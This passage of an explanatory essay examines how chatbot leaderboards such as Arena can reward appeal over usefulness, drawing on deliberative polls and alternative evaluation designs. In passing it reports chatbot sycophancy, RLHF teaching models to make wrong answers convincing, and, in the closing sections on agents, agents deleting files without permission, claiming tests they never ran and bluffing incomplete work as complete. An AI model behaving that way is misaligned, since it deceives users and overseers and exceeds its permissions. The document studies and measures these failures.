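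Private tests also give a company data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google received 19.2% of all the data from Arena's battles and OpenAI received 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. The makers of those models had published the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, but not everything else needed to rebuild them. Fully open models received 8.9%. A single model from Google or OpenAI could appear in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the highest daily figure for the small company Reka was 3.3%.

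LMArena answered that open models made up 40.9% of battles, not under 9%. The two sides are closer than this suggests, because the paper's figures for both kinds of open model add up to 38.6%. LMArena also said it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. Its weighting is meant to keep this from biasing the scores, but companies whose models appear more often still see more of visitors' prompts.

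Those questions are useful because some recur. In Cohere's records, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. Most prompts were new, but a company can still learn from them which subjects visitors ask about. Under an earlier policy, LMArena offered developers samples of up to 20% of the votes from their private tests. According to the October 2026 policy, which gives no percentage, Arena shares conversation data from these tests to help developers improve their models.

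### What happens when companies train towards votes?

LMArena welcomed this use of its data. The Decoder quoted it as saying that if this helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". That is true as long as the changes that win votes also make answers more useful, which sincere voting does not guarantee.

Suppose two companies have equally good chatbots, Alder and Willow, and three months to improve them. Improving accuracy would add 20 points to a chatbot's score, because voters notice only some of the errors it removes. Improving presentation would add 50. Alder's maker chooses presentation and Willow's chooses accuracy, so Alder now leads by 30 points, although Willow gives better advice. A higher score might previously have been a fair sign of a better chatbot, since more capable models tend to be both more accurate and more pleasant to read.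 That connection weakens once companies can improve presentation without improving accuracy.

Testing several versions and keeping the favourite has the same effect. Suppose the 27 versions above differ in appeal and usefulness, that the two are unrelated, and that appeal has three times the standard deviation. If a company selects on the sum of the two, the gain divides in proportion to their variances, nine to one. About 34 of the 38 lasting points would then come from appeal and 4 from usefulness. If some of the appeal came from flattery that made the advice worse, even those 4 could disappear. Something similar happened with OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, which won good ratings and then had to be withdrawn.

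In an experiment that fits this account, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on the same amount of data but varied how much of it came from Arena. They tested each copy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on 500 difficult Arena prompts, where GPT-4o judged its answers against those of another small model.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena prompts | Score on MMLU |
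|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed about the same. LMArena objected that the experiment used a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge, unlike Arena, so it can't show how far a model would climb on the real leaderboard. The flat MMLU score also doesn't show that the answers were no better, because a multiple-choice test would not detect whether they had become clearer or more complete. But the higher win rate did not mean that the model had learned more.

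## Do people judge chatbots differently after deliberation?

An Arena vote is usually a snap judgment, made without checking the answers, discussing them or knowing their consequences. The woman with the loan reads two answers, votes for B and moves on. If she had first read a balanced guide to loans and pensions, talked it over with nine other borrowers, and questioned two financial advisers who disagreed, her vote would have been a considered judgment. Quick votes take less time and effort, and they could replace considered ones if people usually reached the same verdict either way, but if deliberation often changed people's minds, a quick vote would be a poor guide even to the voter's own considered judgment.

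Political scientists have measured changes of this kind for decades, and since 2023 AI companies have worked with them to do so for chatbots.

### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s, partly because ordinary polls record opinions that people barely hold. In an American experiment, George Bishop and colleagues asked people about a fictitious law, the Public Affairs Act of 1975, and about a third gave an opinion.

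A deliberative poll starts with a survey of a representative sample. Some respondents then receive briefing materials that set out arguments for and against each proposal, which an advisory committee has checked for balance. They discuss the proposals in small groups, and each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts with competing views. They then take the same survey again. A control group takes both surveys without the reading or discussion.

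*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes the aim of deliberative polling as learning what a small but representative version of the public would think about an issue if it had the time and resources to consider it more deeply. This resembles Harsanyi's idea of a true, fully informed preference. But participants learn only some of the facts in a weekend, and Fishkin's claim is about what people would think, which may differ from what would be good for them.

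Critics worry that discussion can make judgment worse. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *The Law of Group Polarization* that people who lean the same way tend to move further in that direction when they talk together. Deliberative polls try to prevent this by mixing people at random and giving every group arguments from both sides. Hewitt and colleagues found that opinions moved slightly closer together in four large American polls, with the standard deviation falling by an average of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 10.

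### A weekend of discussion about chatbots

In October 2023, Meta held a Community Forum on how chatbots should treat their users, with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, and the Behavioural Insights Team. Democracy Technologies reported that it was the first deliberative poll initiated by a private company on issues relevant to its own products.

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on the event, in which 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered 38 proposals over one weekend. Each country deliberated separately in its own language, and another 1,108 people served as controls. Participants met by video in groups of around 8 to 12. A computer program, rather than a human moderator, managed the queue of speakers, prompted quiet people to talk and stepped in when someone was rude. Each day's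 session lasted about three hours and ended with a panel of six experts.

The largest changes in several countries concerned memory. One proposal was that chatbots should use people's past conversations to give them the best experience, even without telling them. Before the weekend, 43.7% of the American participants supported this and 35.7% opposed it. Afterwards, 34.0% supported it and 51.8% opposed it. The fall in support accounted for about three-fifths of the rise in opposition, and a fall in the number who said they didn't know accounted for the rest.

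Participants objected to companies remembering users' conversations secretly, not to the memory itself. American support rose from 67.3% to 78.0% when the proposal specified that users would know about the memory and could see and delete their history, and support was above 80% in the other three countries. An Arena battle could not reveal this objection, because a voter sees only the answer, and an answer that draws on secretly stored conversations may look more helpful.

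After deliberation, support for human-like chatbots rose from 37.7% to 53.7% in Spain but fell from 41.9% to 39.6% in Germany, where opposition grew by 8 points. Opposition to chatbots passing for human without the user's knowledge rose in all four countries, reaching 71% in the United States.

Support also rose in all four countries for letting chatbots use a person's emotional cues to guide the conversation, as long as the person knows. Support was highest in Germany (76%) and lowest in the United States (61%).

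Other opinions hardly changed. The share of Americans who wanted chatbots trained to offer friendly companionship but not romance rose from 67.6% before the event to 72.8% afterwards, but the average rating rose by only 0.05 on the ten-point scale, and most of the extra support matched a fall in "don't know" answers. Chang and colleagues argue that such opinions matter too, because people kept them after hearing the arguments against them. This is reasonable, since a belief that has survived objections is better supported than one nobody has questioned, even if both get the same percentage in a survey.

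Participants knew more about chatbots after the weekend, but their knowledge was still limited. In Germany, Spain and the United States, the share who knew what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate, or state false things as fact, rose by 16 to 21 percentage points. But the share of American participants who could pick out an accurate description of how chatbots work rose only from 29.5% to 37.3%. The briefing materials contained the correct answers to both questions.

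### Which changes did deliberation cause?

Some of these people might have changed their minds anyway. They may have read about chatbots in the news between the two surveys, or the first survey may have started them thinking. To allow for this, Chang and colleagues subtract the controls' change from the participants' change:

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

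American participants' average rating of the proposal about secretly using past conversations fell by 0.97 points. The average rating in the control group, which did not deliberate, also fell by 0.37 points, nearly two-fifths as much. The estimated effect of the forum is therefore a fall of 0.60 points.

The table gives the same calculation for each country. An asterisk marks an effect that is statistically significant.

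| Country | Opposed before | Opposed after | Change in participants' rating | Change in controls' rating | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 42.6% | 56.9% | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15* |
| Germany | 49.4% | 62.1% | −0.91 | −0.45 | −0.46 |
| Spain | 36.2% | 47.2% | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.49* |
| United States | 35.7% | 51.8% | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60* |

Participants' opposition grew by similar amounts in Brazil and Germany. The control group's opposition stayed about the same in Brazil, but in Germany it changed about half as much as the participants' did. So we can attribute nearly all of the Brazilian change to the forum, but we can't be confident about the German change.

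The results on emotional cues hold up less well:

| Country | In favour before | In favour after | Change in participants' rating | Change in controls' rating | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 64.1% | 68.0% | +0.48 | +0.49 | −0.01 |
| Germany | 67.0% | 76.3% | +0.40 | −0.22 | +0.62* |
| Spain | 57.8% | 69.2% | +0.70 | +0.09 | +0.61* |
| United States | 54.8% | 61.3% | +0.12 | −0.03 | +0.15 |

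Support rose among participants in every country, but it rose significantly more than in the control group only in Germany and Spain. In Brazil, the control group became just as favourable without attending the deliberation. In the United States, the average rating barely changed, and much of the apparent gain came from people who had previously said they didn't know.

Spain's 16-point rise in support for human-like chatbots is the largest change of opinion mentioned so far that lacks this check, because the published comparison with the controls omits that question. The comparison does include a closely related proposal, that chatbots should be as human-like as possible if the user knows. Spanish support for that proposal rose by almost as much, and the effect was significant, at 0.70 points. Deliberation therefore probably caused a good part of the 16-point rise as well.

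Chang and colleagues compared participants with controls on 36 proposals in each of the four countries, for a total of 144 comparisons. Thirty of the differences were statistically significant, including 11 in Spain but only 4 in the United States. Chance alone would produce about 7, so the forum changed some opinions, but it had no detectable effect in roughly four-fifths of the comparisons.

Even the figure of thirty may be a little high, because the significance tests treat participants as independent. People in the same discussion group hear the same arguments and may change their views in similar ways. With groups of ten and a correlation of only 0.05 between members' changes, 1,545 participants would provide about as much information as 1,070 independent people.

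The controls were also an imperfect match for the people who deliberated. The organisers had divided interested people between the two groups in advance, but attending a weekend event takes more commitment than filling in a second survey. Of the people invited to the event, 38.9% took part, compared with 73.8% of the controls. In Germany, the two groups differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before anyone had deliberated. Subtracting the controls' change adjusts for differences in starting views, but it can't rule out that keener people were also more willing to change their minds.

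### From chatbots to agents and glasses

The next forum, in October 2024, was about AI agents and had around 900 participants from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, plus a control group of about 1,000. CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from the Stanford centre that houses the lab, reports that most participants wanted transparency and consent, and were less comfortable with an agent completing tasks by itself if they couldn't see what it was doing. They preferred to choose what an agent remembers rather than have it remember by default. They also wanted agents to ask clarifying questions before answering.

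That last preference is relevant to the woman with the loan, because only answer A included a request for her interest rate. People who have thought about this in general apparently want something like answer A. They may still vote for B when comparing the two, since answering a question takes more work and B already provides a conclusion.

After deliberating in the 2023 forum, more people in all four countries agreed that people will feel less lonely with chatbots, although the change in Brazil was negligible. In the 2024 forum, support for the same idea fell during deliberation. The countries and technology were different, so we can't say that one group was wrong, but the opposite results are a reason not to treat any single forum's outcome as the considered judgment of humanity.

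Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft then joined the lab's Industry-Wide Forum in November 2025, which brought together 503 people from the United States and India. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the agent to get approval before completing an action. In both countries, people preferred agents that adapt to their culture, and wanted the agent to ask about their customs instead of guessing. In Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, guessing means inferring someone's culture from their location or language.

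These published accounts give the direction of opinion but no before-and-after figures, so they are better evidence of what people thought at the end than of how deliberation changed their views. The lab's associate director, Alice Siu, has announced a 2026 forum with more companies and a wider range of topics.

Meta held a separate forum in the same month on glasses with built-in AI. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports the results for its 319 American participants. Opposition to glasses that constantly process the wearer's surroundings and automatically select what to record rose from 54.7% to 72.7%. Many participants objected on behalf of bystanders who might not want to be recorded. Support for having no rules about using such glasses in public fell from 35.8% to 24.3%.

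These discussions were about glasses, not chatbots, but they let participants hear from people with different interests, which an Arena battle can't do. The landlord who votes on a stern letter to a tenant has no reason to think about the tenant, but in a mixed group of ten, one of the others may well rent. Discussion makes someone more likely to mention people who are absent, though it doesn't guarantee that they will be protected.

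Across the three Meta forums, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab also tracked how many participants thought AI had a positive impact on their lives. The share rose during deliberation in all ten national samples, by 1 to 12 percentage points. Participants may have learned about uses of AI they hadn't known of, or they may have come to view AI more favorably because they spent a weekend discussing it on a platform that uses AI, at an AI company's invitation.

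Among Americans, the share rose during each event but fell between 2023 and 2025. It went from 49.8% to 54.4% at the 2023 event, and from 38.2% to 47.2% at the 2025 event. The samples differed, and the wording changed slightly between forums. Even so, the drop in the pre-deliberation share was larger than the rise over either weekend, so considered judgments should be reported with dates, just as satisfaction scores should.

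### Who took part, and who chose the questions?

Chang and colleagues describe the 2023 participants as highly representative and say the results apply to each country's whole population, but the selection process gives reasons for doubt. The polling company YouGov first surveyed about 16,300 members of its online panels. A third said they would be interested in taking part, the organisers invited most of those, and 38.9% of the people invited accepted. Participants had therefore opted in twice. Of everyone first surveyed, 9.4% deliberated.

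YouGov weighted the results so that each sample matched its country on age, gender and education. But people who give up a weekend to discuss chatbots probably differ from other people in ways that weighting can't correct. Before the event, 59.5% of the American participants said they had used ChatGPT or something similar. Four months later, the Pew Research Center found that only 23% of American adults had ever used ChatGPT. The questions were not identical, but a gap that large suggests that the forum had a much higher share of chatbot users than a random sample would.

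The forum still included a large minority who had not used chatbots, and the lack of such people on Arena is one of its weaknesses. Non-users were generally more cautious than users. For example, they were much less willing to let chatbots say offensive things. During deliberation, the two groups' views usually moved towards each other.

Sponsors influence the results more subtly, through the choice of questions. In 2023, Meta selected the four countries, all of which have many Meta users, and worked with the lab and the Behavioural Insights Team on the design. The proposals covered how chatbots should behave, but not whether people should use them less.

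The wording of a proposal also matters. The one on emotional cues said that a chatbot would use them to "offer the greatest potential support". A company might also use them to keep people talking or to sell them something, and a proposal that mentioned those purposes might have got a very different response. Participants saw arguments on both sides, so they may have considered such purposes themselves, but the survey recorded their opinion of a proposal that mentioned only support.

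A deliberation's agenda can come from legislators, who have their own interests but don't sell the product that people are discussing. For *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* in October 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab used proposals from a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about consumers.

The sponsor can also choose which results to emphasise afterwards. CDDRL's summary of the 2024 forum begins with transparency, consent and security, while Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* begins with personalization. It says the public in the participating regions broadly supports a vision of personalized AI, then mentions that personal superintelligence is on the horizon. Both accounts fit participants' answers, since people accepted personalization on condition that they stayed in control of it, but a reader would remember the acceptance from Meta's account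 and the condition from CDDRL's.

The sponsor also did not have to act on the results. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024), Meta said its teams were reviewing the 2023 findings because they could help with planning future work. Fishkin made a larger claim for the Industry-Wide Forum, saying that involving the public was "ensuring these powerful tools align with societal values". A company can learn what those values are from a forum, but its managers still decide what to build.

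### Do chatbots change opinions as deliberation does?

Hewitt and colleagues used deliberative polls as a benchmark for judging how chatbots change people's opinions. When a chatbot changes someone's opinion, it may have informed them or manipulated them, and people who disagree about politics will disagree about which it was. Hewitt and colleagues suggest comparing the change with the one a deliberative poll produces, because people can accept the polling process as fair without agreeing on where it should lead. It is somewhat reassuring if chatbots move people in roughly the same directions as balanced information and discussion do.

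Their study used 65 proposals on 12 topics from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. Six of the topics came from Meta's 2023 forum, and the rest covered taxes, benefits, energy and elections. The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans, asked each for their opinions on one topic, and randomly assigned each person one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, for ten minutes on average, and the others talked to it about travel. Everyone then gave their opinions again.

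About 44% of the people who had discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. The proposals that gained support in these conversations also tended to gain support in the deliberative polls. This relationship was statistically significant for both the chatbot questions and the American politics questions. People who had talked about travel showed no sign of it, so using a chatbot or answering the same questions twice doesn't alone explain it.

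This result is striking for a ten-minute conversation, but it concerns only averages and directions. The chatbots and the briefing materials probably drew on many of the same familiar arguments, and people may respond to those arguments similarly wherever they meet them. The standard is also rather noisy. For the chatbot questions, it is the opinion changes of 393 Americans at Meta's forum, who clearly changed more than the controls on only 4 of 36 proposals. Hewitt and colleagues point out that such noise would hide a relationship more often than create one, so the true similarity may be greater than it looks.

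Talking to a chatbot did not bring participants' opinions closer together. The standard deviation of their opinions rose slightly, by about 0.1 points, whereas opinions became less spread out in the deliberative polls. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but stayed about the same after the chatbot conversations.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy could be responsible, though they didn't test this. A chatbot that tends to agree with each user will help supporters and opponents of nuclear power become more confident in their opposing views, while strangers in a discussion group are less likely to agree with them. The increase in spread was not significantly larger than in the group that talked about travel (p = 0.07), so it may have little to do with what the chatbots said. More agreement is also not always an improvement,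 since people in a group sometimes converge because they don't want to be the only one who disagrees.

Participants gave the six models considerably different ratings for how accurate, compelling and enjoyable their replies were. DeepSeek V3.1 did well on all three, while GPT-5 scored significantly lower than the other models on most of them. Yet Hewitt and colleagues found no reliable difference in how the models affected people's opinions, which is the most relevant result for a leaderboard. They tested for a difference on each of the twelve topics, and the only significant result, on targets for US emissions, did not survive a correction for having run twelve tests.

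So ranking these models by participants' ratings would give a clear order but no information about which model had moved people closer to their considered judgments.

The study was too small to show that the models had identical effects. About 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so a comparison of two models on one proposal would reliably detect only a large difference, of about 0.6 standard deviations. Differences in ratings were easier to detect because the researchers could pool ratings across all twelve topics, which gave them about 500 people for each model.

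Hewitt and colleagues don't want developers to train their models to match deliberative polls. A chatbot might improve on the polls, for example by correcting a mistake that the experts and briefing materials had not corrected. Scoring the chatbot on how closely it matches the polls would then penalize the improvement.

### What does this imply for votes on answers?

In the forums, people's considered judgments were usually much the same as their first reactions, so the results don't support a simple argument against Arena. If the same were true of judgments about chatbot answers, giving every Arena voter a weekend of discussion would be very expensive and would barely change the ranking.

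However, opinions about policies and votes on answers can go wrong for different reasons. Someone who answers a survey question about chatbot memory may never have considered the subject. An Arena voter has just read both answers and nearly always has some reaction to them, but she does not know whether the advice is right, and she would not learn this from a discussion about principles.

People can also hold a considered opinion about chatbots and vote against it without noticing. For example, a man might decide after a weekend of debate that chatbots should respectfully correct users who are wrong. He might then ask one about a quarrel with his sister and vote for the reply that takes his side, because he doesn't think he is wrong. Both his opinion and his vote are sincere. The forums measured only opinions, so their results don't show how common such conflicts are.

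Deliberation also takes place before people have lived with the results. In 2023, participants considered whether future chatbots should be human-like or respond to emotions. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, friendlier chatbots lost much of their appeal within a month, which suggests that people may find it hard to predict how they will feel about such chatbots, however carefully they discuss them.

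The forums are most useful for matters that voters can't see in a battle or have no personal stake in, such as what a company does with stored conversations or how a product affects bystanders. A vote between two answers provides no evidence on these matters, so even an imperfectly representative group that has heard both sides adds some.

### When people judge answers more slowly

A direct test would ask people to judge the same two chatbot answers twice, first immediately and then after time to think, fact-checking or discussion. Such experiments are hard to find, but there are several similar ones.

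In Chiang and colleagues' study, graduate students checked facts before judging Arena battles. They were not the original voters, so comparing their judgments with the original votes can't separate the effect of checking facts from the effect of expertise. Liang and colleagues asked the same shoppers twice, but the shoppers had learned how their purchase turned out before the second time, so any change in their answers may not be due to deliberation alone.

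A debate can help people choose the right answer when they don't have the facts. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues asked people to choose between two answers to questions about stories they hadn't read. People were right 60% of the time without help, and 88% of the time when they could follow a debate in which two AI models argued for opposite answers and quoted from the story. The setting made the right answer easier to find, because every question had one correct answer and the program verified the quotations. On Arena, the two answers may both be partly right, and nobody points out their flaws.

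More time alone may help less. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people between three and ten minutes to decide whether a chatbot's answer was correct. Developers' usual training on human approval made the model better at making wrong answers convincing, so those answers fooled people more often. A voter who spends five minutes rereading such an answer may only become more confident that it is correct.

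Deliberation can make people's judgments worse on questions of taste. In 1991 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste and rate strawberry jams. Students who first wrote down their reasons for liking or disliking each jam agreed less with experts than students who didn't. In a later study, Wilson and colleagues let students choose a poster to take home. Those who had analysed their reasons were less happy with their choice a few weeks later. Wilson's explanation was that people give too much weight to reasons that are easy to put into words. If he is right, asking people to justify a vote between two jokes, or two condolence messages, could make the vote a worse guide to which one they will be glad to have.

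Deliberation should therefore matter most on questions where voters lack information that someone could give them, such as questions about tax or medicine, and least where their own reaction matters most. An experiment could test this directly by taking real battles on both kinds of question and randomly assigning people to vote immediately, after checking facts, or after a discussion.

An experiment comparing immediate votes with considered ones would not need to be very large to find a serious problem. If a chatbot won 60% of immediate votes but only 50% of considered ones, a loss of about 70 Arena points, about 390 votes in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Discussion groups would need more votes, because their members influence each other. But the top two chatbots on the November leaderboard were only 7 points apart. To find out whether deliberation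 would erase a lead that small, researchers would need about 39,000 votes in each condition, and no deliberative poll on AI has been close to that size.

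## Which changes would make a leaderboard track interests better?

Some reforms, such as HUMAINE's census weighting and the local stability rule, change whose approval counts. Style control changes how much credit a chatbot gets for length and formatting. None of these reforms gives the woman with the loan information she lacked when she voted for answer B. To track her interests better, a leaderboard needs evidence from outside the vote. That evidence could come from experts, tests of how chatbots treat people, records of what AI agents did, or the woman herself a month later.

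The table compares these designs with Arena's present battles.

| Design | What it measures | Who decides what counts as good | Main cost | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd votes | Which answer a visitor prefers at first sight | Each visitor | Very little per vote | Write longer or more agreeable answers, test many versions |
| Slow expert ratings | Whether an answer survives checking | Experts chosen by the operator | Up to hours of skilled work per answer | Train on the same experts' tastes |
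| Tests with simulated users | Whether a chatbot does things that experts consider helpful or harmful | The people who write the tests | Computing and expert checks | Train on the published tests |
| Records of real sessions | What an agent did, and whether it reported it truthfully | Whoever defines a failure | Access to people's private work | Avoid difficult tasks |
| Citizen-written criteria | Whether answers follow rules that a panel wrote | A sample of the public | Running the panel, then grading answers | Follow the wording of a rule and ignore its purpose |
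| Delayed votes | Whether a user is still glad of an answer weeks later | The same user | Waiting, and losing most of the voters | Give cautious advice that nobody regrets |

### Experts who take their time

Surge AI, which disagreed with 52% of the Arena votes it sampled, has launched a rival leaderboard called Antidote. Lawyers grade legal reasoning, doctors grade medical advice and senior engineers grade code. The raters use prompts from their own past, often weeks old, so they may already know how the matter turned out. They run the code, open the citations and can spend hours on a single response. Surge wants them to identify the answer a person would still be glad of a month later.

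Style control could not have caught the errors that raters found in two of Surge's examples. In one, a user asked how to repair their dopamine receptors, and one answer cited a medical study after every claim. Raters who knew pharmacology and neuroscience opened the links and found real papers that had nothing to do with the claims. In the other, a user who worked in Latham, New York, asked where to live, and a rater from the area found that most of the restaurants in one answer did not exist.

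However, the raters are predicting how people would feel in a month, without seeing what happens after each new answer. They may know how their original problem ended. That is very useful for a software bug, because the engineer knows what fixed it, but less useful for decisions that involve luck. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed in 1988 that people think worse of the same decision when it happens to turn out badly.

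Experts who ask about their own fields are also unusual users. A cardiologist can spot a false claim about the heart but may prefer an answer that a frightened patient couldn't follow. Antidote should therefore be good at detecting errors but less good at showing whether the people who most need an explanation would understand it.

Surge's launch article doesn't state how many experts took part, how often they agreed or how large the margins of error are. These figures matter because slow ratings are expensive. If one chatbot beats another in 55% of comparisons, it takes about 780 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each took an hour and experts earned $100 an hour, comparing just those two chatbots would cost $78,000.

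Surge also has a conflict of interest. It sells labs datasets labelled by its experts, according to Contrary Research, which publishes company profiles for investors. It also recruited researchers and organised expert review for a study by Anthropic, whose models it ranks. A lab that wanted to climb Antidote's leaderboard might well buy Surge's data to do it. Arena has a similar conflict, since it sells evaluations to the companies on its leaderboard. Either company could reduce some of the suspicion by letting outside experts regrade a random sample of its comparisons.

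### Testing how a chatbot treats people

MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a test of how chatbots behave towards their users. The test covers 460 desirable behaviours, such as recommending professional help for a mental health problem, and 349 undesirable ones, such as making value judgments on the user's behalf. Some of the behaviours came from experts and others from existing benchmarks.

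For each behaviour, an AI model writes three situations and adapts each one for a teenager and an adult. A second model plays the user in a multi-turn conversation and pressures the chatbot at planned moments. A third model reads the transcript and decides whether the behaviour occurred. With 809 behaviours, six versions of the situations for each, and ten chatbots, the first release contains 48,540 conversations.

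The chatbots showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant tests, but avoided the undesirable behaviour in only 53.1%. They did worst on learning and skills, where the figures were 45.9% and 16.3%. They often did a student's thinking for them, or gave a recommendation when the user needed to reason through a decision. Answer B might fail such a test because it gives a firm recommendation.

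Some failures appeared only after several turns. One chatbot gave a user a balanced way to think about a job offer, then told them to decline it when they pressed for an answer. Someone voting after the first reply would have missed this.

Experts considered 81.4% of a sample of conversations realistic. They agreed with the AI judge's verdict in 80.5% of assessments and disagreed in 6.9%. When the judge graded the same conversations three times, it gave the same verdict every time in 82.5% of cases.

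An external panel then provided 297 ratings on 18 behaviours, and its majority verdict matched the judge's in 83.3% of cases. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, so the team also reported Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The value was 0.667, which implies that chance agreement would have been 50%. The judge's agreement with the panel was therefore two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect.

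The panel members agreed less with each other. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, their scores ranged from 0.121 to 0.538, depending on the behaviour. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised this measure, advised against drawing even tentative conclusions below 0.667. So the AI judge can match the majority while the experts still disagree about what some of the behaviours mean.

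These checks test whether the judge interprets a conversation as experts do. They don't show that users of a high-scoring chatbot end up better off, and MIT Media Lab says its scores don't directly measure effects on users. ImpactBench counts pet names and terms of endearment against a chatbot, yet in Kirk and colleagues' trial, a month with a much friendlier chatbot made no detectable difference to people's emotional health. Failing an ImpactBench test isn't itself evidence of harm, though such language may still harm some vulnerable people or take longer than a month to cause harm.

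Using an AI judge also risks favouritism, since Arena found that AI judges pick their own responses 70% more often than people pick them. Deciding whether a particular behaviour occurred leaves less room for this than choosing the better of two answers, but using judges from several companies would still be sensible.

ImpactBench publishes a profile of each chatbot's strengths and weaknesses and does not name an overall winner. A family choosing a tutor can look at the results for learning, while someone planning their finances can look at the results for finance. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 models under pressure and found that those that behaved well in one category tended to behave well in others, which suggests that a single score may not lose much when people compare models. A profile can still be useful alongside a single score, because the best chatbot overall may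 be much worse at supporting learning than at protecting privacy.

### Watching what agents do

Records of real sessions avoid the problem of simulated users. In October 2026, Arena released its Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which people gave AI agents tasks. It tests for unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. Some agents deleted files without permission, and some claimed to have made checks they never made. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models. Newer generations did better than older ones, but the leading models still failed in ways that mattered.

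A false report clearly shows the difference between approval and interests. If an agent claims that a program passed every test, its user will probably be pleased. But if the record shows that the agent ran no tests, the user didn't get what they asked for, even if they approved the work. Nobody has to settle what a good life is to recognise this failure. Failure rates also have a meaningful zero, which Arena scores lack.

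Arena's main leaderboard for agents doesn't use pairwise votes either. Arena (2026) assigns a model to each session at random and then measures what happens. Its first version, in June, used five signals:

- whether the user clicked approve or disapprove
- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaint
- whether the user accepted the agent's attempt to fix a mistake
- how quickly the agent recovered after a command failed
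- whether the agent tried to use a tool that did not exist

For each signal, Arena estimates

net improvement of model *k* = average result with *k* − average result across all models

where every model usually counts equally in the second average. Random assignment ensures that the model with the best reputation doesn't get all the hardest jobs.

Three of those five signals still depend on the user's opinion, so an agent could do well on them by lying convincingly. Arena has seen agents present incomplete work as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A leaderboard based only on bad behaviour could favour agents that attempt very little, because they have few chances to delete anything. Buyers need to see both how much useful work an agent does and how often it misbehaves.

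Records and tests can also protect people who never see a chatbot, such as the victims of a scam. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reported on Arena's first safety ranking for agents, which used 735 dangerous requests from real conversations. Arena ran each request five times on each of 15 open-weight models in a sealed environment, and other models graded the results. The agents complied in about 15% of runs on average, from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash. They complied more often with requests for scams (18.9%) than for cyberattacks (11.6%).

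However, Arena alone decides what counts as a failure in its index, and outsiders can't easily check verdicts about private files. Arena could ask users to let independent auditors see a sample of their sessions.

### Letting the public write the criteria

A panel of citizens could take some of these decisions away from companies and experts. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that studies public participation in decisions about technology, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot. The participants used Polis, a website where people propose short statements and vote on each other's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

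The organisers removed duplicate statements, kept those that had support across different groups of voters, and turned them into principles. About half of the ideas overlapped with those Anthropic had already written. The public's version emphasised objectivity and impartiality more.

Anthropic then trained one chatbot on the public's principles and another on the company's own. This kind of training has an AI model compare two answers and choose the one that follows a principle better. The comparison is like an Arena battle, except that the judge applies the public's principle instead of a visitor's taste, so a leaderboard could use the same method.

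The chatbot trained on the public's principles showed less bias than the other one in a test covering nine social categories, and did about as well in language and mathematics. Yet people who compared the two chatbots found them similarly helpful and harmless. An ordinary preference ranking would have missed the difference in bias that the more specific test detected.

But the organisers still had a lot of influence. They decided which statements meant the same thing and how much agreement was enough. They also left out statements on which groups disagreed, including one that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Citizen-written criteria may therefore give the least guidance on questions where people's values differ most.

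Graders may also interpret general rules differently. Two graders could agree that a chatbot should respect people's independence and still disagree about answer B. The panel could reduce this problem by grading some sample answers as well as writing rules, ideally after hearing from experts. Participants in Meta's 2023 deliberative poll, for example, could have turned their opposition to secret memory into a rule requiring companies to disclose what a chatbot stores. An auditor would have to check that rule, because it concerns the product rather than the wording of an answer.

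### Asking the same person again

A delayed vote lets users correct their judgments. Arena could ask voters whether it may contact them in four weeks. It would then show them the question and both answers again, and ask whether they had followed either one, what happened, and which they now preferred.

Arena now reveals the chatbots' names after the first vote, so it would have to change that to keep this second vote blind. It could let volunteers choose to learn the names only at the end.

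In Liang and colleagues' study, shoppers' ratings of two chatbots diverged only after the shoppers learned how their purchases had turned out, which shows how much difference delayed ratings could make. But each shopper dealt with only one chatbot, whereas a voter sees two answers and can usually follow only one. Arena could get clearer evidence by randomly giving each volunteer one answer and later comparing ratings between the people who received different answers.

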